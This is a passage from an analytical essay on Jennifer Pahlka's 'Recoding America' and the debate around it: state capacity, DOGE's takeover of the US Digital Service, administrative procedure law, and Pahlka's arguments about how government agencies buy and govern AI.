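Moynihan doubts that lawyers' taste for procedure explains much, since lawyers dominate German administration too, and Germany builds things. In his view, American courts have claimed more and more control over agencies, and the agencies protect themselves with paperwork. He cites a study by Scott Limbocker, Jennifer Selin and Bill Resh, who found that agencies hire more legal staff as they face more litigation, even when one compares an agency only with its own past. This corrects Klein's summary of "The Procedure Fetish" more than the article itself, which discusses judges at length. Pahlka also agrees about the courts, and told Cowen that people in the bureaucracy are "always waiting to be sued". But no judge ordered California to ask about burial plots, and fear of litigation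 can't explain rules that agencies impose on themselves when nobody is threatening to sue.

An essay in Boston Review argues that decades of conservative attacks on the New Deal and civil rights agencies produced many of the procedural limits, and that lean budgets made officials afraid to take risks. Liberals share the blame, in its account, because they too came to prefer procedure to substantive goals.

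### The wrong government

Bagley has since shifted his argument from Washington to state and local governments, working with David Schleicher, a law professor at Yale. *The State Capacity Crisis* (Schleicher and Bagley 2025) argues that scholars have been examining the wrong governments. States and localities run the schools and police, build almost all public infrastructure and employ far more people than the federal government. A shorter version for the Social Science Research Council gives three reasons why these governments perform badly. Voters know almost nothing about their state representatives and choose them by national party, so they don't punish bad performance. State administrative law is at least as strict as federal administrative law, which gives well-organised groups a veto. And states must balance their budgets, so they cut services or raise taxes in recessions, when people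 need the most help.

The last of these reasons supports much of Moynihan and Demsas's argument, since it makes money a separate cause of weak capacity. The first weakens Bagley's earlier hope that better websites might win political support for reform. If voters don't notice who runs the unemployment office well, a governor gains little by fixing it. Pahlka's cases support the shift to the states, because states run both unemployment insurance and food-stamp applications. But even critics who agree that the trouble lies in the states disagree about the remedy. Moynihan thinks a single federal unemployment system would have coped better with the pandemic than the state systems that collapsed, whereas Schleicher and Bagley want reformers to repair state government.

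### Hanson's question

The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, thought *Recoding America* contained enough dramatic failures to make many readers libertarians. He cited the software that controls GPS satellites. The Air Force gave Raytheon a $1.5 billion contract for it, the price rose to $6.2 billion, and the satellites went up before the software was ready. Pahlka blames outsourcing for such failures, but Hanson noticed that her own history includes a reason the government began to outsource. After 1921 the government built a steel plant because it thought private steel cost too much, and the plant produced steel half as good at three times the price.

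A writer at Econlib, a libertarian site, dismisses "state capacity" as "a euphemism for state power". Hanson's criticism is more useful because he accepts Pahlka's aim and asks how she would achieve it. She wants to hold public servants accountable for outcomes instead of process, but he found almost nothing in the book about how to do this. Investors remove the head of a failing start-up because their own money is at stake. Who would dismiss an agency head, and how bad would the results have to be? What would happen if that person claimed to be doing their best while sending billions to friends who would reward them later? A handful of small successes under gifted civil servants doesn't show how this would work. Pahlka herself writes that politicians don't get re-elected for simplifying things.

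Pahlka replied that she didn't really know the answer yet, but suspected it involved paying for projects in stages and learning to ask different questions. Cowen pressed her on the same point in March 2025, arguing that accountability for outcomes always turns back into accountability for process. She agreed that staff learn to hit a target without achieving what it stood for, and suggested changing targets more often as agencies learn. That doesn't answer Hanson's question about who does the dismissing. But the lack of an answer doesn't make his case for small government, since voters who want unemployment insurance will still want it after hearing how badly it runs.

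### DOGE

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order that turned the United States Digital Service, which Pahlka had helped to found, into the US DOGE Service. Elon Musk's team now had an opportunity that reformers had wanted for decades. Within a month it had fired many of the service's staff, including the official in charge of information security for the veterans' website, and another 21 employees resigned on February 25. Tavoulareas (2025), who had been on the service's first agency-level team, wrote about the change with some bitterness in *DOGE Understands Something the US Policy Establishment Does Not*. She conceded that the new administration understood, as few others had, that whoever controls the government's computer systems can speed up or block any policy.

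Pahlka neither joined DOGE nor condemned all of it. In KFF Health News' *She Co-Founded the Office That Became DOGE. Now, She Sees 'Irresponsible Transformation.'*, an interview from that February, she objected to "very indiscriminate" cuts and to stopping payments illegally, without Congress's permission. She agreed with DOGE that the government relies far too much on contractors. She warned governors and mayors that officials who don't change things responsibly and fast enough invite someone else to do it irresponsibly.

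By March she told Cowen she felt sad "that we didn't try" to do it in a more orderly way. Cowen asked whether this was simply what trying looks like after thirty years of milder efforts. In reply, Pahlka distinguished "go energy" from "stop energy". She said the team behind Direct File, a government tool for filing taxes, had built it faster and more cheaply than usual while surrounded by ten times as many people and rules meant to stop them. In her view, a reformer has to tell the two apart before cutting, or the people who get things done will go first. She also worried that specialists would be hard to win back.

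Pahlka acknowledged that DOGE's ideas resembled her own. She had called for a shock to the Defense Department, and an Air Force official had told her that only a 50% cut would change behaviour. When the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy, then expected to help lead DOGE, proposed dismissing half the bureaucracy by Social Security number, she was alarmed that their arguments "rhyme". She said the difference was that she wanted government to work.

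Callaci and Vaheesan regard DOGE as one possible answer to frustration with red tape and a warning about where that frustration leads, because untrained programmers wrecked the professional bureaucracy that any capable state needs. They also point to the detention camp that Florida built in the Everglades in days under Governor Ron DeSantis's emergency powers. The camp is an awkward comparison for Klein's favourite story, because Shapiro also used an emergency declaration. Emergency powers can speed up the building of a motorway or a prison camp, so a movement that praises speed needs some way to distinguish between such uses.

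Callaci and Vaheesan don't claim that Musk took his ideas from Pahlka or Klein, and DOGE did not carry out Pahlka and Klein's programme. It cut staff, whereas Pahlka had mainly wanted to remove the constraints on them. DOGE is therefore weak evidence about what cutting procedure would do, but better evidence that an administration can use the language of reform for other purposes. Few people who wanted a better-run state are pleased with the results. Kim (2026), in *DOGE Is Done, But the Wreckage Remains*, argues that DOGE left Americans exposed to lasting threats to their health and safety. Moynihan (2026), in *DOGE vs. Civic Tech*, found it hard even to establish whether DOGE still exists. Its temporary organisation ended in July 2026. A permanent one survives on paper but appears inactive, and many of the projects on its website date from the Digital Service under Biden.

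### Dismantling, and what to keep

In his Harvard discussion with Pahlka, which took place amid these events, Moynihan feared that the country was sliding towards authoritarianism, with control of the bureaucracy as a central part of the plan, and that people would confuse the real problems of government with the attack on it. Pahlka shared some of his concern about broken norms. But she said many civil servants had hoped that DOGE would take a chainsaw to the rules that kept them from serving the public, "And we didn't get it." She then proposed, as an admitted provocation, "further dismantling the administrative state in service of state capacity" before anyone hurried to rebuild. *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation* (Selker, 2026) reports both positions.

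In context, she seems to have meant rules. Her examples that day were New Jersey's unemployment insurance rules and a civil service system that Congress had not substantially reformed since 1978. She advised future officials to work out whether each constraint comes from statute, regulation or mere habit. Moynihan would accept much of this, since he named proceduralism and politicisation as the government's two main problems. But the administrative state includes agencies and their staff as well as rules, and after a year of mass firings her phrase invited the confusion he was worried about.

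Mechanick makes this argument more carefully. He says presidents can be too weak to build a railway yet strong enough to threaten democracy because the law constrains them in the wrong places. From the 1960s Congress added special studies, consultations and hearings to the basic duties of the Administrative Procedure Act. Mechanick calls this the "hostile turn", and thinks it imposes heavy burdens and prevents almost no abuse. Meanwhile the Supreme Court created what he calls "ad hoc exceptions" to the Act. In 1992 it exempted the president, and in 1993 it made many discretionary spending decisions very hard to challenge. An administration can therefore withhold money from a political enemy's railway tunnel almost at once, even though it may spend years defending the paperwork for a wind farm.

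His evidence comes from Trump's second term. When the administration tried to halt a wind farm that was 80% complete, a court blocked the attempt within a month, using the Act's ordinary ban on arbitrary decisions. Five later attempts against other offshore projects all failed within six weeks. Courts used the same Act to protect New York's congestion charge and to block a cap on overhead payments for research grants. Mechanick knows of only one case in which a statute of the hostile turn restrained an alleged abuse, over the conversion of a warehouse into an immigrant detention centre. The quick rulings also weaken Pahlka's complaint that the courts are too slow to stop Trump, at least where the harm is a stalled building site. Her complaint may still hold for dismissed specialists, who may have found other jobs by the time a judge rules.

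Mechanick would repeal the extra studies and consultations, require a rigorous comparison of costs and benefits for a small number of major decisions, and make presidential action and spending subject to the courts again. He would also let the federal government override baseless local obstruction, as it did for mobile phone towers. He rejects the proposal by some abundance supporters to keep the procedures but bar lawsuits over them, because that would disable useful procedures too. He differs here from Bagley, whose candidates for cutting included several kinds of lawsuit.

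Mechanick makes a stronger case about the Act than about everything he wants to repeal. A count of the statutes judges enforced against Trump leaves out the bad projects that agencies quietly redesigned because they expected a review, which is the benefit Callaci and Vaheesan claim for NEPA. Mechanick also assumes that extra procedure has done as much damage across the rest of government as it has to highway building, but his figures on highway construction costs don't establish this. Still, he replaces a quarrel over how much procedure to have with a question that people can investigate one statute at a time.

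Moynihan has moved towards the same combination from the other direction. In *The Department of Now*, published on December 1, Moynihan (2026) proposed a federal department that would improve services, build digital platforms, oversee important contracts, and answer to Congress and the public. Pahlka could have proposed most of this. The requirement to answer to Congress reflects what happened to the Digital Service, which a president turned into DOGE with one signature.

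## What reached policymakers who deal with AI

On January 10, 2024, a year before DOGE took over the Digital Service, Pahlka put her case to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee at a hearing on AI. The official hearing page, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024), describes her as author of *Recoding America* before mentioning that she is a former White House official. This is the clearest record of contact between the book and people who make AI policy, although the book itself hardly mentions AI.

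In *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*, Pahlka (2024) told senators that results would depend mainly on agencies' competence, and much less on how tightly Congress constrained their use of AI. She said an agency could harm people despite tight constraints, or gain nothing from AI despite orders to plunge into it. She thought constraints mattered, but said "AI safety experts are better suited to discuss these than me." She wanted agencies to have more skilled people and to burden them less. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Improving government capacity is key for AI deployment, experts tell Congress*, she advised senators to also ask what they could remove when they give an agency an order.

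Her main story was about purchasing. Jez Humble was an early recruit to 18F, a federal team that helped other agencies with technology. He wanted to rent computing power from a cloud provider. Cloud customers pay for what they use, so they don't have to guess their needs in advance, but the contracting officer couldn't proceed without a fixed quantity. After more than two hours, the officer explained that when the government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. Humble eventually bought his cloud services, but on far worse terms than a private company would have got.

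Pahlka expects AI to fit this kind of purchasing even less well, because an agency has to keep testing an AI system for as long as it uses it. She overstated one reason when she said that AI systems are "literally learning all the time", since most commercial models in 2024 stayed fixed until the developer released a new version. But her example still shows why continued testing matters, because a medical system developed on one hospital's patients can perform very differently at another hospital, even if the software doesn't change.

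She therefore asked Congress to move its funding from the project model to the product model. In a project, staffing rises sharply when the contractor arrives and drops after the launch, and the agency asks for a larger sum when the software fails or ages. A product team starts small, tests the riskiest parts first and grows slowly. Pahlka argued that this costs less in the long run, which is plausible, but she gave the senators no data they could check. She described her graphs as fictional but representative, and her summary table gives no source for its claim that starting with 85% of cases costs a tenth as much.

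Pahlka responded to worries about biased algorithms by pointing to the present system's errors. She said that one in six decisions on food-stamp eligibility was substantively wrong, and that counting procedural errors raised the rate to 44%. This is a good reason to compare AI with real caseworkers rather than perfect ones. But an average doesn't show who suffers from the errors, a concern Tushnet raised about the 10% whom a new system leaves out. Different caseworkers make different mistakes, while a single system that misjudges one kind of household may do so in every office. Pahlka accepted that badly applied AI could make things worse.

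### How a safeguard hardens

That September, Pahlka (2024) developed the argument in an essay called "AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity". Her main example is a federal law on information security, which lists about 300 measures and expects a software team to choose the relevant ones. Before the team can launch anything, managers at several levels have to sign off, and most of them can't tell which measures matter. If something goes wrong, a missing measure will look like negligence. Requiring all 300 is safest for everyone in the chain, so the team spends months or even years on a checklist, has less time for testing, and ends up with less secure software.

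Her Senate testimony included a similar case from the book, about the late and costly GPS software. In 1996 Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, to give general guidance on making computer systems work together. Someone used a particular component as an example. Lower offices turned this example into a recommendation and then a requirement. People throughout the hierarchy came to believe Congress had mandated the component, and nobody could get permission to remove it, even though it broke the software.

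Pahlka feared the same for President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. She found its safeguards reasonable on paper. They included public consultation, studies of the effects on different groups, a way to appeal against an AI system's decision and a right to opt out. But the Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and it can hardly offer an appeal for every envelope. Pahlka also warned that if agencies consulted the public as they do for regulations, which takes four years on average, the technology would be out of date long before they finished. In one example she gave of the cascade already at work, an official in charge of a health data programme had told researchers that certain programmes sending in data could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic mathematical analysis. The agency eventually resolved the mistake.

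Pahlka's prediction has hardly been tested. OMB's draft guidance implied that agencies should consider dropping an AI system after negative public feedback, and a revision clarified that they didn't automatically have to. The final version of March 2024 kept its strictest requirements for uses that affect people's rights or safety, and allowed waivers. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply. Four months later, the Trump administration replaced the guidance with a memo that promotes adoption more strongly but keeps chief AI officers and minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. Both versions are milder than what Pahlka feared, but she argues that mild wording at the top becomes stricter as it passes down through the bureaucracy. To test that, someone would have to collect the memos that lower offices wrote and find out which projects were delayed as a result. The "algorithms" ban is a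 single case, and it came before the final guidance had taken effect.

A survey of the states provides better figures on the imbalance Pahlka describes. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge*, reports the survey, which the association of state chief information officers conducted in 33 states and territories. Of those that answered, 97% had AI policies or guidance and 83% had a process for reviewing proposed uses, while 56% had no dedicated AI budget and 75% named short staffing among their biggest challenges. States have clearly adopted rules faster than they have added staff, but the figures don't show that reviews are delaying harmless uses. The association concludes that chief AI officers should have full authority to set and enforce standards, and expects this to reduce the burden on agencies, whereas Pahlka had predicted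 that such officers would add another layer of approval.

Some critics of big government also favor adding rules for how agencies use AI. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, a commentary for the libertarian Reason Foundation, Sill (2026) calls for clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability, whether agencies run the AI themselves or vendors run it for them. Pahlka agrees that constraints are necessary but doubts that a risk-averse agency will apply them proportionately.

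### Using AI to shorten the rules

In February 2026, Pahlka appeared on The AI Policy Podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the description of the episode, *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government for the AI Era*, she discussed how AI could help public servants challenge outdated practices and help policymakers simplify regulations.

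Pahlka explained on ChinaTalk how AI could help simplify government programmes, using New Jersey's 7,119 pages of unemployment insurance rules as her example. A programme with so many rules may cope in ordinary times, but it may struggle in a crisis, when it has to handle ten or twenty times as many claims. AI can now read all the rules and draft a much shorter version, which the host estimated would once have taken tens of thousands of hours. Pahlka said of AI, "It can rewrite the law, but it cannot get that law passed." She thinks nobody has really tested whether politicians would accept a simpler programme, because nobody has shown them one.

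In her Senate testimony, Pahlka had warned against a more tempting use: using AI to manage the complexity while leaving the rules as they are. One algorithm would then deal with another, and no human would understand the programme.

The host guessed that AI could sort out about 80% of the rules before reaching political disagreement. Pahlka liked the number but wouldn't commit to one herself, and another of her remarks suggests that it is too high. She said legislators often write detailed rules because they can't agree on a goal. One may want a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms while another wants it to hold down costs, and the rules are the only thing they both accept. In such cases AI can't produce a neutral shorter version, because whoever asks for the draft has to choose the goal that the legislators avoided choosing.

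### Busier or better?

In March 2025, on Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked Klein how the federal government should prepare for artificial general intelligence, and suggested that lay-offs were an early step. Klein wanted to decide first what the AI was for. If it proposes many more promising drugs, he said, the delay moves to the next stage, where companies need animals and volunteers for testing. The government would need more staff in some places and fewer in others, so he wanted it to be much easier to move, hire and dismiss people. Cowen pointed out that the image-generation company Midjourney had eight employees at its most innovative. Klein answered that he wanted to see the AI working before anyone fired the people it was supposed to replace.

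Klein thought the AI of early 2025 was not ready for most core government systems. Progress since then makes lay-offs easier to imagine, but it also strengthens his point about bottlenecks, because more capable AI creates more work for the next stage.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026), an economist who studies regulation, doubts that more capacity would improve decisions. Broughel was responding to Nick Caputo of Johns Hopkins University, who had argued that AI could help bureaucracies reason better and make their reasoning easier to inspect. Broughel objects that this argument ignores officials' incentives, because an agency that has decided for other reasons can use AI to write a more impressive justification.

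His main example is the public comment. A well-informed comment used to take time and often a lawyer, so an agency could infer that the sender had something at stake and probably knew something useful. AI lets anyone produce one. Fraud was a problem even before that. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fabricated. Agencies may respond by discounting all comments, which would give people with real knowledge less reason to write.

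Caputo concedes that agencies need better incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary, but replies that AI could provide some of the incentive, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly. This would catch errors and contradictions, but it would help much less when an agency keeps its real reasons out of the file, which is the case Broughel has in mind.

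A California pilot illustrates the dispute. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom convenes tech industry leaders to advance government efficiency and effectiveness* (2026), the state's recycling agency used AI to group similar comments on a proposed rule. The agency processed more than 1,200 comments about 30% faster, and staff still reviewed and answered every one. That eases the kind of bottleneck Klein describes, but the state measured speed and didn't report whether the rule improved. A sender could also easily use AI to vary a thousand comments so that each seemed to need separate attention.

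Pahlka shares much of Broughel's diagnosis, though he was not writing about her. Both think that officials' careers reward the wrong things and want agencies to answer for outcomes. Hanson's question about who would dismiss a failing agency head is therefore as awkward for Broughel as for Pahlka.

### Who used the argument?

Officials who express views like Pahlka's are easy to find. Showing that the book influenced them would require an official who cited the book or her advice as a reason for a decision.

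Senator Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the 2024 hearing, is the most obvious example of a policymaker whom the book's ideas may have reached. Federal News Network reported him telling the witnesses that their testimony would "help inform the committee's future legislative activities". Committee chairs often say this, and Peters had his own plans. In *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* (2024), he mentioned five hearings on AI in the previous year and promised to outline the "guardrails" that the technology requires. One of those hearings had dealt with procurement.

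In June 2024, Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which did not become law. It would have required agencies to classify AI uses by risk and write safeguards into contracts, and it proposed trials of more flexible purchasing. The trials resemble what Pahlka asked for, but another witness, New Jersey's chief innovation officer Beth Simone Noveck, had also asked for simpler purchasing. The committee certainly heard Pahlka's argument, but the evidence shows only that the bill agreed with her on purchasing, not that she influenced it.

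Pahlka's essay gives a more direct example of persuasion. Staff in a congressional office asked her how they could help a particular agency perform better. She suggested asking what was holding it back, and they learned that the agency had almost no freedom to move money around. They agreed that a flexible fund might help. Pahlka doesn't name the office or the agency, and the problem was about budgets, not AI.

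The best evidence of Pahlka's influence on the Biden White House concerns OMB's guidance. She told ChinaTalk that she and Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sent OMB a letter while it was working on the text, warning that guardrails would turn into barriers. OMB then softened the passage on negative feedback that she later criticised in her essay. This was a change in the direction she wanted, but OMB was hearing from many others, so the letter may not have caused it. There is no comparable evidence for the Trump White House. Its AI officials share her impatience with procedure, but they could easily have acquired it without her book.

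California has gone furthest in recognising her, giving her a formal role as well as praise. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom advances government effectiveness and efficiency with new executive order* (2025) named "Jen Pahlka (author of Recoding America)" as a member of the California Breakthrough Project, a group of mostly technology executives who advise the state on efficiency. By June 2026 the project claimed credit for sorting more than 32,000 state positions into eight categories and saving $12 million by pooling eight departments' technology contracts. She would probably approve of both, but the state doesn't attribute either to her, and she was not among the members it listed at that month's meeting. Newsom had put her on the unemployment task force well before the book came out, so he may have chosen her for her experience rather than the book.

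Groups close to Pahlka are also involved in California's AI work. In December 2025 the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced partnerships to build and evaluate new government services. The partners include the Tech Talent Project, which she had praised to the Senate, and US Digital Response, which she helped found. These partnerships show the reach of the civic technology movement more than the reach of the book.

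The case that the book influenced Garlin Gilchrist, Michigan's lieutenant governor, is weaker still. His official biography, *Lt. Governor Garlin Gilchrist II*, describes him as a software engineer who wants to make government work better for families. He could easily have reached that view through his own career.

The evidence is thin and consists mostly of invitations. Pahlka has testified, advised and given interviews as the author of *Recoding America*, but no AI policymaker in these cases has publicly named the book as the reason for a decision. She may still have influenced some decisions, since this kind of influence often goes unrecorded.

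### Regulating the companies

All of this concerns AI that agencies use themselves. Pahlka writes in her essay that her concern is "exclusively the use of AI within government operations", and she sets aside the separate question of whether a government can regulate the companies that develop AI.

Peters told Nextgov/FCW that the way the government buys AI will affect the whole economy, and that procurement is an effective way to think about regulating AI. California took a similar approach in March 2026, when Newsom signed an order on standards for companies that sell AI to the state. Neither policy is Pahlka's idea, and both would add conditions to a purchasing system that she wants to simplify. But if they succeed, her sandbag story becomes more important, because officials like the one who needed to know how much cloud to order would be helping to regulate AI developers.

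Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the idea of state capacity to advanced AI. They argue that artificial general intelligence could make states oppressively strong, or leave them without authority relative to private actors who have the technology. They build on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about the balance between state and society. They write about the power of the state as a whole, which is a broader subject than Pahlka's account of how government carries out laws meant to help people.

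Her argument about hiring would transfer most easily to AI policy. She told the Senate that about half of federal hiring attempts fail, largely because personnel staff screen applicants for jobs they don't understand. In one case from her essay, Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software. When he applied for a job there, personnel staff rejected him and advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years. He got the job after senior officials intervened. A regulator of AI companies could lose good applicants in the same way.

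An AI regulator would also have to compete for staff with the companies it regulates, a problem that Pahlka mostly avoids. She reassured the senators that the government doesn't need many of the people to whom OpenAI was paying million-dollar signing bonuses, because agencies will mainly use models that others have built. But a regulator does need some of those people if it has to check developers' safety claims.
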